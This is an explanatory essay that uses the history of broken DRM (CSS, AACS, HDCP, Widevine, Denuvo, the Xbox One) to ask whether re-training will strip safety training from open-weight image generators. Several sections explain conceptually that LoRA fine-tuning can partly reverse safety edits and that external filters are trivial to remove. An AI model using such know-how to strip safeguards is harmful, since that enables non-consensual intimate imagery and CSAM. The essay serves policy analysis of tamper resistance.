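# Does the history of broken DRM predict that safety training in open-weight image generators will be removed by re-training?

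## What is being compared?

Digital rights management (DRM) means technical locks that let a customer play or run a work but not copy or alter it freely. Film, music and game companies have sold works under such locks for decades, and outsiders have broken many of them, including the Content Scramble System on DVDs. An image generator is an AI model that turns random noise into a picture, guided by text, an uploaded image or both. Some developers publish their generators as open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and then run and modify the model. Before release, these developers may train the model not to produce certain pictures, especially non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Anyone who downloads the model can train it further, which may undo this safety training.

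In both cases, a company releases a restricted product to people who may want it unrestricted and who can work on it in private for as long as they like. How much we can learn about image generators from the history of DRM depends on how similar the two cases are beyond this, and on exactly what we want to predict.

### Locks on films, songs and games

DRM is the attempt to keep what Stamp's *Digital Rights Management* calls "remote control" over a digital work after it is sold. Godwin's *What Every Citizen Should Know About DRM* traces the earliest efforts to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when companies selling software for personal computers noticed how easily customers could copy it. Films, music and books followed as they became digital. A digital work is a sequence of bits, and Kiayias's *Managing the Unmanageable* points out that anyone who plays it on their own fully functional machine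 can copy those bits perfectly or change them.

The usual tool is encryption, which scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key (a secret number) can unscramble it. Encryption works very well for its original purpose, which is to keep an attacker from reading what a sender sends to a receiver. In his *DRM talk for HP research* (2005), the writer Cory Doctorow gives the example of a shopper who sends a credit card number to an online store while an attacker tries to capture it on the way. When a company sells a locked song, however, the receiver is also the attacker. The company must give that person the scrambled song, a player that can unscramble it and the key, because the song won't play without all three.

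Apple's FairPlay, the DRM on songs from the early iTunes Store, stored the encrypted audio and its master key in the same file. The master key was also encrypted, and a further key on the customer's computer decrypted it. The customer's computer therefore held everything needed to recover the unencrypted recording, and the protection worked only as long as the customer could not find the keys or observe the player using them.

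Designers can limit the damage from a leaked key. If one master key opens every work, a single leak breaks the whole scheme, a weakness that cryptographers call "Break Once Break Everywhere". Godwin describes designs with a separate key for each work, or for each combination of work and player, so that a leak exposes much less. The operator may also be able to revoke a leaked key so that it does not open newly issued works. But no arrangement of keys can stop viewers from recording a film as they watch it, if need be by pointing a camera at the screen, because the film has to be unscrambled to be watched.

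### From noise to picture

The user of an open-weight image generator also holds everything needed to run it, but unlike a DRM-protected file, the generator doesn't contain a finished picture that a key could unlock.

Generation begins with the prompt. A component called a text encoder turns the words into numbers that capture the subject, the setting, the lighting and so on. The model then starts from pure random noise, rather like the static on an old television. Runway's *How AI video generation works* describes these opening steps for video, and image generators share them. Next, a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers) removes the noise little by little. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives the rule for a single step, which in words is:

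new picture = current picture + (change in t) × v

Here t is the noise level, which runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a clean picture. The network uses the current noisy picture, t and the encoded prompt to compute v, the "velocity", which gives the direction and rate of change for every pixel.

The network learns to supply v from examples. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), on an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sets out the procedure. The developer takes a clean training picture x₀ and some random noise ε and mixes them:

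xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

The network takes the mixture xₜ as input and predicts ε − x₀, the noise minus the clean picture. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction across a huge collection of pictures.

We can check this with a single pixel whose clean value is 0.8 and whose noise value is −0.2. Halfway along, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.3, and the correct velocity is −0.2 − 0.8 = −1. Going from t = 0.5 to t = 0 is a change of −0.5, so the rule adds (−0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 and returns the pixel to 0.8. In real use, there is no clean original behind the noise. The network's estimated velocity therefore leads towards the average of all the clean pictures that would fit the noisy image and the prompt. One big step would produce a blurry picture, so the model takes many small steps and makes a new estimate at each.

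People often call all such systems diffusion models, though many recent ones are, strictly speaking, flow models. *Spatially-Grounded Flow Matching* (2026) explains that classical diffusion follows a path with random disturbances, while a flow model follows a fixed path from a given patch of noise to a given picture. The distinction hardly matters for the comparison with DRM, because both kinds keep what they have learned in their weights, which further training can change.

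### What further training changes

The weights are the adjustable numbers in the network, often billions of them. What the model can draw and what it has learned to avoid drawing both depend on these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones because most developers who release weights withhold the training code and data. People can still change the model without that code and data, and the developer cannot recall the weights after release because others will already have copies.

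Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It repeats the loop described above: mix an example with noise, compare the network's prediction with the right answer, and adjust the weights slightly. For example, a dog owner can fine-tune a generator on a few photographs to teach it what their dog looks like. When developers use fine-tuning to suppress certain outputs before release, it is called safety fine-tuning. If they use it to stop the model from making certain changes to an uploaded photograph, such as undressing the person in it, the result is called an edit restriction.

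"Re-training" here means fine-tuning by someone other than the developer. "Stripping" is a narrower term for changing the weights so that the suppressed behaviour returns while the model's general quality survives. A person can weaken a safeguard without intending to, or wreck a model without getting anything useful out of it.

The most common way to fine-tune a model without producing a whole new copy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The weights in one layer of a network form a table, W. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry in W, but LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains a correction to it. The correction is the product of two smaller tables, B and A, and the layer behaves as if its weights were W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, they contain 16,000 numbers in total, less than 2 percent as many. The corrections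 for all the layers make up an adapter, a small file that people can share and add to their own copies of the model.

An adapter typically teaches a model a drawing style or a character, but the same method works for other purposes. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports that LoRA fine-tuning partly reversed safety edits in the image models tested. An adapter file holds only the changes to a model, so it is much easier to share than the complete model, just as a leaked key is easier to share than a film collection.

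### Where a safeguard can sit

A developer can act on the training data, the weights or the software around the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) follows this order through a model's life. Data filtering comes first. The developer leaves unwanted material out of the training set so that the model does not learn it directly. Someone who wants the missing ability then has to teach it to the model rather than restore something the model had already learned. Safety fine-tuning comes later and changes a model that may already have learned the unwanted material. An external filter is a program separate from the weights that checks prompts before they reach the model or pictures after the model generates them.

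An external filter can be very effective when a company runs both the model and the filter on its own computers, because the customer sees only what gets through. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) mentions OpenAI's DALL-E 3, a closed image generator, as a system in which language models help to block unsafe requests. Someone who runs a generator at home can leave the filter out. The generator works just as well without it, because the steps that turn noise into a picture don't depend on the filter. The same paper gives the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an early open-weight generator, as an example of a guardrail that malicious users could easily remove.

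*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both call external filters trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. DRM has a similar safeguard in the "do not copy" mark, which, as Godwin explains, protects nothing unless every device looks for it and obeys it. Tse and colleagues still credit filters in open releases with preventing accidental misuse and deterring unsophisticated users. But only safeguards in the training data or the weights can offer any resistance to a determined user who has the weights on their own machine.

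The dispute is over tamper resistance, which is how much further training a safeguard withstands before the suppressed behaviour returns. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make removal sufficiently laborious. If this is right, it is more useful to ask how much effort and money removal takes, and what its consequences are, than whether it is possible.

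### Five claims inside one question

"The safeguards will be removed" sounds like one prediction. It contains at least five:

1. Someone will strip a given model.
2. It will happen soon after release.
3. The stripped model will draw about as well as the original.
4. Many people will use it.
5. Total harm will rise as a result.

Any of these can hold while the next one fails, so the sections that follow answer each of them.

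The claim that DRM's history seems to support most strongly is that someone will remove a given model's safety training. The computer scientist Dan Wallach wrote in *Copy Protection Technology Is Doomed* (2001) that systems meant to restrict copying had always been defeated, and he saw no reason for that to change. One capable person anywhere in the world is enough, but that person has to care, and an obscure or mediocre generator could keep its safeguards because nobody bothered to remove them.

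Timing matters because a protection can be worth having even if it is eventually broken. A game publisher that earns most of its money in the first weeks may be content with a lock that fails in the third month. A safeguard that outlasts people's interest in a model has likewise served much of its purpose. But tamper resistance is a poor guide to how long a safeguard will last. Casper and colleagues observe that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

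Someone who has the key to a film can get an exact copy of it. (Pointing a camera at the screen gives a worse copy, but few people need to do that once the key is out.) Re-training an image generator to remove its safety training, however, changes weights that may also help it draw hands, faces and fabric, so image quality could suffer. Only experiments can show by how much.

The most useful disagreement among writers on DRM was over how many users a breakable lock would still stop. Its defenders said that a lock need only stop the average person, like a speed bump. Doctorow, in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, replied that the average person only has to search for a copy that somebody cleverer has already unlocked. Tse and colleagues make much the same argument about models, since one modified version can reach many users. In partial support of the defenders, Schneier, in *The Fallacy of Trusted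 Client Software*, called any attempt to limit people on their own computers "doomed to failure" but granted that it "keeps the honest honest". Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. Doctorow's reply probably applies only partly to image generators, because an unlocked film plays on almost anything, while a generator stripped of its safeguards still needs a suitable computer and someone willing to set it up.

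Harm is the furthest removed from the technical question. Godwin notes that the DVD market kept growing strongly after the break, and *Copy Protection Technology Is Doomed* observes more broadly that people keep buying works they could get illegally. Neither shows that the breaks did no harm, since sales might have grown faster with the locks intact. For AI models, Bengio and colleagues describe an approach based on marginal risk, which is how much a release raises the danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If unrestricted generators are already in circulation, a newly stripped one adds harm to the extent that it is more convincing, easier to use or attractive to new people. Bengio and colleagues also warn that increases in risk that look acceptable one release at a time can add up.

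The two cases also differ in who is harmed. Breaking DVD locks threatened the income of film companies, which could measure their sales and adjust their prices. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM, and the people harmed by these images have no comparable way to recover what they lose.

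## How was the DVD's Content Scramble System broken?

The film studios worried about copying before they sold any DVDs, because digital copies, unlike copies of videotapes, lose no quality. The electronics companies needed films to make their new players worth buying. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000) that the studios adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), which Matsushita and Toshiba had proposed, in 1996, and that DVDs reached the shops early in 1997. By October 1999, anyone with a Windows computer and a DVD drive could download a free program that removed the protection.

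Court records and mailing-list archives show that at least half a dozen people helped break the Content Scramble System, though the popular story credits one Norwegian schoolboy. Some of the contributors never learned each other's names. The records and archives also show two separate failures. One manufacturer left its key exposed, and then people found that the cipher (the scrambling method itself) was so weak that they didn't need a manufacturer's key.

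### A chain of keys

CSS uses three kinds of key. The studio scrambles the film with a title key, the title key with a disc key, and the disc key separately with each player key. Manufacturers build the player keys into their players. Touretzky (2001), in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement*, puts the number of player keys at 409, so every disc carries the scrambled film, the scrambled title key and 409 scrambled copies of the disc key.

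To play a disc, the player uses its own player key to unscramble the matching copy of the disc key. It then uses the disc key to unscramble the title key, and the title key to unscramble the film.

CSS had many player keys so that the studios could revoke any that leaked. Each DVD held 409 copies of the disc key needed to play it, each encrypted with a different player key, and each manufacturer had one or two player keys. If a player key leaked, the studios planned to leave the copy encrypted with it off new discs. Other manufacturers' players could still play those discs.

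Companies needed a licence to make DVD players. According to the Oslo first instance court's *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003), each licensee received one or more player keys and had to keep them secret and build its players so that customers couldn't extract them. Hundreds of manufacturers took out licences, and all of them had to protect their keys successfully.

A DVD player of the late 1990s had no connection to the studios, but it had to play films that came out years after it was made. Each player therefore had to be built with the unscrambling method and at least one key inside it. A chip can hide a key fairly well, but the licences also covered programs that played DVDs on ordinary computers, where the owner can inspect everything the program does. Stig Frode Mjølsnes and Håkon Styri, two experts who advised the Norwegian police, wrote that a player made only of software "hardly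 satisfies" the requirements for keeping a key secret.

The keys were also short. A CSS key has 40 bits, each a one or a zero. When the industries agreed on the system, US export law prohibited encryption with longer keys, according to the Norwegian appeal judges Skjæggestad, Stavang and colleagues (2003), in *The Norwegian DVD case*. The security writer Bruce Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, saw no reason for the limit, since no intelligence agency needed to decrypt films. But the export rules applied to encryption in general, and the studios wanted to sell DVDs worldwide.

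### September to November 1999

Several groups had been looking for a way around CSS. Some enjoyed the challenge. Others resented region codes, which stopped discs sold in one part of the world from playing in another and helped the studios charge about twice as much in Europe as in the United States. Users of Linux, a free operating system, had no DVD player because the CSS licence required secrecy, and Linux programmers usually publish their source code, the human-readable form of a program.

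People could already copy DVDs without breaking the cipher. In April 1999 a Russian known as "Landy" captured the unscrambled film from a licensed player while it was running. This did not help Linux users, who still needed a licensed Windows player to unscramble the film.

On 11 September, Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old in Norway, chatted online with someone called "mdx" about finding a player that protected its keys badly. On 22 September mdx told him that a third person, "the nomad", had the code for unscrambling CSS. The code came from XingDVD, a Windows program. Xing's licence required the company to encrypt the key inside the program, but it had not, apparently through an oversight, according to the *Wired* articles reprinted in Widescreen Review's *Norwegian 15-Year-Old Breaks The DVD CSS Piracy Protection* (1999). Johansen later testified that a German collaborator, apparently the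 nomad, had found the unscrambling method in about three days and told him it was not difficult. Johansen repeated the work and agreed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Transcript of Trial* (2000).

A rival group, Drink or Die, was just as quick. The Berkman Klein Center's *Informal DeCSS History Timeline*, a Harvard chronology based largely on posts to LiViD, a mailing list for Linux video programmers, lists an announcement of the group's program, Speed Ripper, on 22 September. In a joint statement dated 4 November, dEZZY, MultiAGP (Johansen's nickname) and German dood (1999) wrote that the two groups had cracked CSS independently and at the same time. The dates fit that account. However, the British programmer Derek Fawcus, who had received a copy of the unscrambling code by 1 October, found that it used the same key as Speed Ripper. This suggests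 that both programs depended on Xing's mistake, but it doesn't disprove the claim of independence, because two groups searching for the worst-protected player could easily have found the same one.

Johansen released his program, DeCSS, on 6 October. It combined the nomad's unscrambling code with code that Fawcus had written for a separate check, in which a computer's DVD drive checks that the player is licensed. Johansen's own contribution was to put these together and add a Windows interface, so the Norwegian newspaper that credited him with breaking the code gave him too much credit. But the interface let people who knew nothing about programming use DeCSS, which would otherwise have interested mainly specialists.

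Johansen said he wanted a DVD player for Linux and had written a Windows program only because Linux couldn't yet read the DVD file system. The New York judge noted substantial questions about this explanation, but the Norwegian appeal judges accepted it.

Johansen did not intend to publish the source code of DeCSS, because it contained the Xing key. If the studios learned which key DeCSS used, they could revoke it, and the program would stop working on new films. He put the source code online by accident on 6 October and removed it the same day, but a programmer named Brian Demsky had already downloaded it. On 9 October, Demsky sent Johansen about 400 player keys, which he had identified with his own program. *Wired* reported that Johansen and his partners had guessed more than 170 keys. But according to the emails that the Oslo court of first instance examined, most of the credit belongs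 to Demsky, although the nomad tested several of the keys.

On 25 October somebody anonymously posted the source code to the LiViD list. Parker (1999), in *Cease And DeCSS*, attributed the release to Johansen's group. The chat logs suggest otherwise, since they show that the leak irritated Johansen. The Berkman Klein Center's chronology lists CSS code posts by Fawcus and several others between 22 and 26 October, which is consistent with an anonymous post on the 25th but doesn't identify who made it.

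Frank Stevenson, a programmer at a games company in Oslo, came across the published code and decided to study it to improve his skills in cryptography. In the *Transcript of Trial* (2000) for his own day in court, he said that it took him three days to find three weaknesses, and that a more capable person could probably have done it faster. Only one player key was public when he joined the list, and he testified that it could not open *The Matrix*. (This is hard to reconcile with Johansen's announcement that DeCSS worked on that very film. Perhaps DeCSS contained a second key, as the Oslo court found only that the code held "at least one".)

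According to the chronology, Stevenson posted code on 27 October that defeated CSS without a key. *More on CSS* (Stevenson, 1999), his summary of 30 October, shows that he got there in stages. He began with a method that recovered a key if he already knew a few bytes of the unscrambled data. A day later he showed how to work out other player keys. Many soon appeared on the list, though he admitted in court that he couldn't be sure his code had produced them. His last method opened a disc without any player key.

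On 28 October, Fawcus posted instructions that gave the public its first way to play DVDs on Linux. *Wired* brought the story to a wider audience on 1 November, and Stevenson published his full analysis a week later.

### How weak was the cipher?

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a million of them a second needs about 12.7 days to try them all, and on average finds the right one in half that time. Each extra bit doubles the time. The Norwegian appeal judges regarded 64 bits as the minimum for reasonably secure encryption. A 64-bit key would take up to about 585,000 years to find at the same speed.

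A 40-bit key was therefore too short for any design, and the designers also failed to make good use of every bit. Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, reported that he could recover a disc key in about 2²⁵ trials using only information on the disc. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| What the attacker is looking for | Number of trials | Time at a million trials a second |
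|---|---|---|
| Any 64-bit key, trying every value | 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion) | about 585,000 years |
| Any 40-bit key, trying every value | 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) | about 12.7 days |
| A CSS disc key, with no player key | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | about 34 seconds |
| A CSS key, with six bytes of the cipher's output already known | 2¹⁶ (65,536) | less than a tenth of a second |

These times are close to what happened in practice. Stevenson's home computer, with a 450 MHz Pentium III processor, found a disc key in less than 18 seconds. But Skjæggestad and colleagues write that CSS offered only 16 bits of effective protection and that Stevenson's program could unscramble a disc in under a second. The 16-bit figure matches the last row of the table, which assumes that the attacker already has part of the answer. For someone who has only the disc, 2²⁵ is the fairer figure, which is still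 about 33,000 times less work than trying every possible key.

The cipher was weak, but it lasted for more than two years. Its designers had kept it secret, which may have delayed the break. But the secrecy also prevented outside experts from examining the cipher and reporting its flaws, so these came to light only after millions of players were in people's homes.

### The leak and the weak cipher

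DeCSS did not rely on Stevenson's work, although the two failures became public within weeks of each other. Johansen testified that the discovery of the secret method, not any weakness in the cipher, made the program possible. Stevenson didn't need the Xing key for his last result, but he did need the method, which he had learned from the leaked code.

If Xing had hidden its key properly, the break would probably have come a little later. Greg Maxwell, a Linux programmer, told Parker that the break was inevitable and that the release of the method had brought it forward by perhaps a few months. David Moskowitz, who ran a software company, told *Wired* that he had used a monitoring device to watch DVD hardware unscramble a film on his own computer. Every licensed player contained the method, so someone only had to extract it from one player, and the cipher was weak enough that they could then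 have worked out the rest.

If Xing had made the same mistake but the cipher had been strong, revocation might have worked for new films. DeCSS would still have opened every disc already on sale, but the studios could have left the Xing key off later ones, and the other 408 keys would have stayed secret until someone extracted another from a player. Johansen feared such a revocation when he tried to keep his source code private. The studios did stop using the Xing key, as Touretzky notes, but by then newer programs could recover a title key in less than a minute without any player key.

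The weak cipher was therefore the more serious of the two failures, because it turned a leak the designers had prepared for into one they couldn't contain. CSS is also a limited guide to other protections, since a later designer can avoid exposing a key or using a weak cipher but still has to put a key in the customer's player.

### Why nobody could repair it

Nobody can rewrite a pressed DVD, so every disc sold before the studios dropped the Xing key would always carry an entry that the key could open. A better cipher on new discs would not have protected the old ones, and by August 2000 the studios had released more than 4,000 titles in the United States.

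The players were almost as hard to change. More than five million American households owned one, and most players were built to read only CSS. If the studios had switched to a new cipher, existing players would have needed a firmware upgrade, a change to their built-in software, to play new films. *Wired* suggested that manufacturers might have to upgrade the firmware anyway. But living-room players had no internet connection, so many owners would have had to send theirs in or buy another.

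Revoking every known key would have been no better. By November 1999, practically all the keys were known. *DVD cracks* (Assange, 1999), a post to a cryptography mailing list, forwarded an item from the newsletter *NTK* pointing out that revoking them would make every hardware player sold so far useless. Revoking the Xing key alone had already stopped players that relied on it from playing new films. This hurt customers with a licensed player but did not affect anyone using one of the newer unlicensed programs. Stevenson's last method needed no player key, so even a completely new set of keys would not have stopped it as long as the cipher stayed the same.

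The industry could more easily change products it had not yet sold. In early December 1999 it announced a delay to DVD-Audio, a new music format, while it tried to develop a better version of CSS. Two weeks later, Pioneer said it would release its DVD-Audio players without CSS and add encryption later through a firmware upgrade.

At first, the damage to film sales may have been small. Sending an uncompressed film over a Norwegian home's ISDN line would have taken about 12 days, according to Skjæggestad and colleagues, and a DVD burner cost about 20,000 kroner. Parker noted that blank recordable discs still cost more than films in the shops. Less than a year later, the New York court took the threat more seriously. By then, a free compression program could shrink a film to fit on a blank CD that cost about a dollar, and the studios' expert had swapped one film for another over the internet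 in about six hours. Copying became easier as connections got faster and burners got cheaper, while the discs already sold kept the same protection.

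## Did later DRM schemes last longer, and why?

Some later schemes lasted much longer. Microsoft's Xbox One games console went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its core protection until March 2026. But the successor to the DVD's Content Scramble System (CSS) failed within a year of its launch, although its designers had fixed almost everything that was wrong with CSS. Where the company kept its secret, what it could still change after the sale and how long the protection had to work all mattered more than stronger encryption, which explains little of the difference.

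### AACS, built to survive a leak

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protects films on Blu-ray discs and on the discontinued HD DVD format. AACS keys have 128 bits, compared with 40 in CSS. A computer that tries a million keys a second would need about ten trillion trillion years to try them all. The cipher, AES, was public, so cryptographers had examined it thoroughly before the first disc went on sale.

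The designers also assumed that some keys would leak. A player holds a set of secret device keys, from which it can calculate a much larger set of processing keys. Each film has its own title key, and the disc carries several copies of it, each encrypted with a different processing key. The player finds a copy it can decrypt, calculates the processing key for that copy, and uses the resulting title key to decrypt the film. If a player's device keys leak, the studios can make new discs on which those keys can't be used to decrypt the title key.

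The damage from a leak depends on which key leaks. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, explained at the time that a title key opens one film, while a set of device keys opens every disc that the player can play. According to CDRinfo, Michael Ayers, a spokesman for the body that licenses AACS, told *PC World* that each hardware player had its own keys, so the body could revoke one player without affecting any other. Under CSS, revoking a key had cut off all the players that relied on it.

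But people could also play the discs on ordinary computers with programs such as WinDVD, and the leaks came from those programs. The first HD DVD films went on sale in April 2006, and about eight months later, in late December, a hacker known as muslix64 showed that title keys could be recovered. Somebody still had to extract and publish a key for every film. According to TechNewsWorld, the licensing body insisted that this was not an attack on AACS itself and blamed the design of the players.

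That defence lasted only a few weeks. In February 2007 another hacker, Arnezami, published a processing key. Such a key should have opened a few discs at most, but because of a quirk in how the licensing body had chosen the keys for the early discs, this one opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market. AACS had lasted ten months, while CSS, with its far weaker cipher, had lasted more than two years, probably in part because fewer people had been trying to break it. By 2006 there was an experienced community with its own forums, and it had AACS player programs to study almost from the start.

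### Revocation against new leaks

Schneier (2007), in *More AACS Cracking*, thought the interesting question was how well the two disc formats would recover. The licensing body, AACS LA, could not simply revoke the leaked keys, because law-abiding customers used the same player programs and would have been unable to play new films. It first had the software companies write new versions, then announced that it had expired the old keys and told customers to update their players online.

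Responding to a compromised player key took months. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explains that new keys alone would have been useless, since attackers could have repeated their earlier steps. The software companies had to restructure their programs so that attackers would need to start again. Player manufacturers were also entitled to 90 days' notice before the licensing body revoked their keys, and the studios then had to press and ship new discs.

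The Princeton centre guessed that attackers would need about three weeks to extract keys from the new software. If they need 21 days and the next revocation takes another 90, each round lasts 111 days. New discs would resist copying for only 21 of those days, or 19 percent of the time. Even that figure overstates the studios' protection, because the newly extracted key would also open discs released during the three weeks. A film released on the tenth day would be protected for 11 days.

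The first discs without the leaked keys were due in the shops on 22 May 2007, but by 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, had already updated its program to copy them. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently taken a key from a different player and kept it secret until the licensing body had revoked all the others. An attacker with a few spare keys can repeat this, releasing each one only when the previous one stops working. On 23 May someone posted a processing key for the new discs in a comment on the Princeton centre's blog.

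Later results were more mixed. One new version failed in August 2008 on the day its first film came out, but two versions from that autumn lasted about six months before anyone publicly reported breaking them. Companies selling copying programs may have broken them sooner and kept quiet. The licensing body has kept replacing keys since then, and its version numbers have passed 80. Revocation stopped leaked keys from opening new discs, as its designers intended, but it couldn't protect discs already in people's homes, and the attackers usually moved faster than the disc factories.

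### A master key that was on nobody's device

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts pictures and sound sent by cable from a player to a screen. Each device has its own set of keys, which the licensing body generates from a single secret master key. Before sending anything, the player checks that the screen is authorised, and it can refuse a screen whose keys the licensing body has revoked.

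In September 2010 somebody published the HDCP master key, and Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine. Anyone who has it can generate as many valid device keys as they like, so revoking them one at a time is now pointless. The leak exposed all of HDCP's first version but not version 2, which Intel had introduced in 2008 with different keys. However, *Now Playing in Plaintext* (Ruytenberg, Karvandi and colleagues, 2026) notes that HDCP still has known vulnerabilities.

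HDCP's first specification dates from February 2000, so the master key stayed out of public view for more than ten years. Low demand for the key is a likelier explanation than a strong design, since researchers had warned as early as 2001 that HDCP would not keep it safe. Anyone who wanted to copy a film could decrypt the disc and get the original file, which was more convenient than recording an enormous stream of uncompressed video from a cable.

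### Streaming: the same films at different levels

Streaming gives the strongest evidence about hardware, because one company protects the same films both with and without hardware protection. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (2023) describes the three security levels of Google's Widevine, the most widely used streaming DRM. At L1, the highest, the device decrypts and processes the film inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the computer cannot read. At L2, it decrypts the film there but processes the video outside. Both levels depend on a unique key installed in each device at the factory. L3, the lowest, uses software alone. Most phones support the higher levels, while desktop computers usually get L3.

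The software level, L3, has failed repeatedly. Researcher David Buchanan announced a weakness in it in January 2019, and Google fixed it before anyone published code. In October 2020, KrebsOnSecurity's *Google Mending Another Crack in Widevine* (2020) reported that another researcher, Tomer Hadad, had released a working browser extension. Google promised an update, but Hadad called the problem "an inevitable flaw because of the use of software" rather than an ordinary bug. The record since then supports him. In August 2026, Roudot and Sabt (2026) presented an attack that saves any film protected by Widevine's desktop software in a playable form, on Windows and Linux.

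Google can tolerate breaks in L3 to some extent, because streaming services choose what to send to each device. In 2020 they used L3 only for low-quality streams and kept high-definition video for L1 and L2, so breaking L3 gave pirates a poorer copy. The higher levels lasted longer even though they protected the more valuable video, which makes the case for hardware stronger than the dates alone would.

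Ruytenberg and colleagues found no earlier reports of vulnerabilities in either Widevine L1 or the highest level of PlayReady, Microsoft's equivalent. They recovered perfect copies of the audio from both, but not the video. They told the vendors in September 2025 and were still waiting for a response in June 2026. A fix may be expensive, because several of the remedies they considered would make the audio hardware in today's computers obsolete.

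Hardware protection can also fail without anyone defeating the design. In August 2025, certificates for PlayReady's highest security level, which protects 4K films, leaked online. These digital credentials identify trusted devices. Red Hot Cyber reported that the source was unknown, but that Microsoft had confirmed the leak was real by asking GitHub, its code-sharing site, to remove the files.

The operator of a streaming service can respond much faster than a Blu-ray studio. A disc carries everything a player needs, while a streamed film needs a licence from a server, and the operator can withhold it. According to Pingoru's *DRMtoday incident* (2021), many Android devices abruptly stopped getting licences on 23 June 2021 after Google revoked an L3 certificate, and a company that supplies licences to streaming services logged almost nine hours of disruption. Customers lost access to films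 they had paid for, as they had after the DVD revocation, but this time Google could reverse the decision the same day.

Vendors can also require the services themselves to update. Microsoft issued a new version of its licence server on 4 September 2025 and gave partners six months to install it, according to the release notes in Axinom's *PlayReady API*. The release came weeks after the certificates leaked, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the leak prompted it.

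None of this has kept films off pirate sites. TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub* reports that material protected by Widevine almost always ends up there. A service may have millions of devices it can trust, but a film leaks if someone copies it from just one of them. Streaming DRM has therefore protected its keys much better than it has protected any particular film.

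### Denuvo and the first weeks of sales

Denuvo sells copy protection that publishers build into individual PC games. A protected game has to obtain a licence online before it will run on a new computer, and checks throughout its code look for signs of tampering. The customer's computer holds the whole game, including the checks. The first protected games came out in September 2014, and by December a Chinese group had announced that it had broken the protection.

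The time to the first break means less for Denuvo than for AACS, because a break normally opens only one game. Hackers have to start again on the next one, and Denuvo can change its protection in the meantime. Publishers also don't expect the protection to last forever. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that large publishers such as Square Enix often remove Denuvo about half a year after a game's release, to avoid paying for a licence they no longer need. By then the game has made most of its sales, so a break after three years costs the publisher little.

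In 2026 even this limited aim was in trouble. In early September hackers broke six well-known games in about a day, including *Mortal Kombat 1* from 2023. Those games were old, so breaking them matters little, but the same article reports that a hacker known as voices38 broke Capcom's new game *Pragmata* in only a month, and that the protection on a new *Lego Batman* game failed very soon after release. InternetUA suggests that voices38 had improved his tools until they worked on almost any new release. If so, Denuvo now gains less from giving each game a separate lock, because what hackers learn from breaking one helps them break the next more quickly.

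On 16 September, *Irdeto-Tochter Denuvo reicht Klage gegen voices38 ein* (Sobiraj, 2026) reported that Denuvo had also sued the hacker voices38 in a US federal court, and that voices38 seemed relaxed about it. The suit concerns cracks for 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that, within two weeks, a group that had bypassed the protection on dozens of games had shut down, and that one member had cited the legal action as a concern. Denuvo depends on few people being able to break it, so the loss of one group may give publishers some time, although the cracks already in circulation still work.

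### Twelve years for the Xbox One

On a games console, unlike a PC, one company designs the chip, the operating system and the shop. The Xbox One ran only software with Microsoft's digital signature, and Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* notes that this restriction held for years after the launch in November 2013. Hackers eventually broke into other consoles of the same generation. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* credits the Xbox One's long resistance to several layers of defence, a hardened start-up process and strong cryptography. CSS had depended on nobody knowing how it worked, but Microsoft was open about much of the Xbox One's design. One of its security engineers, Tony Chen, gave a detailed public talk on the design in 2019, as Pure Xbox (2026) recalls, and the console remained unbroken for more than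 six years afterwards.

In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a successful attack on the Xbox One at the RE//verse conference. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, repeats a description of it as a complete compromise. The attack lets the console's owner run unsigned software at every level of the system and decrypt games. Microsoft cannot repair the consoles it has sold, because the flaw is in code that was permanently written into the chip at the factory.

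The practical effect has been small so far. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* notes that the attack works only on the original model and is too complex for widespread use. Each owner would have to do delicate work on their own console's hardware, whereas one person's program let anyone with a computer copy a DVD. Microsoft released the Xbox One's successor in 2020, so by 2026 the protection had outlasted the years in which the console earned most of its money.

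### The schemes compared
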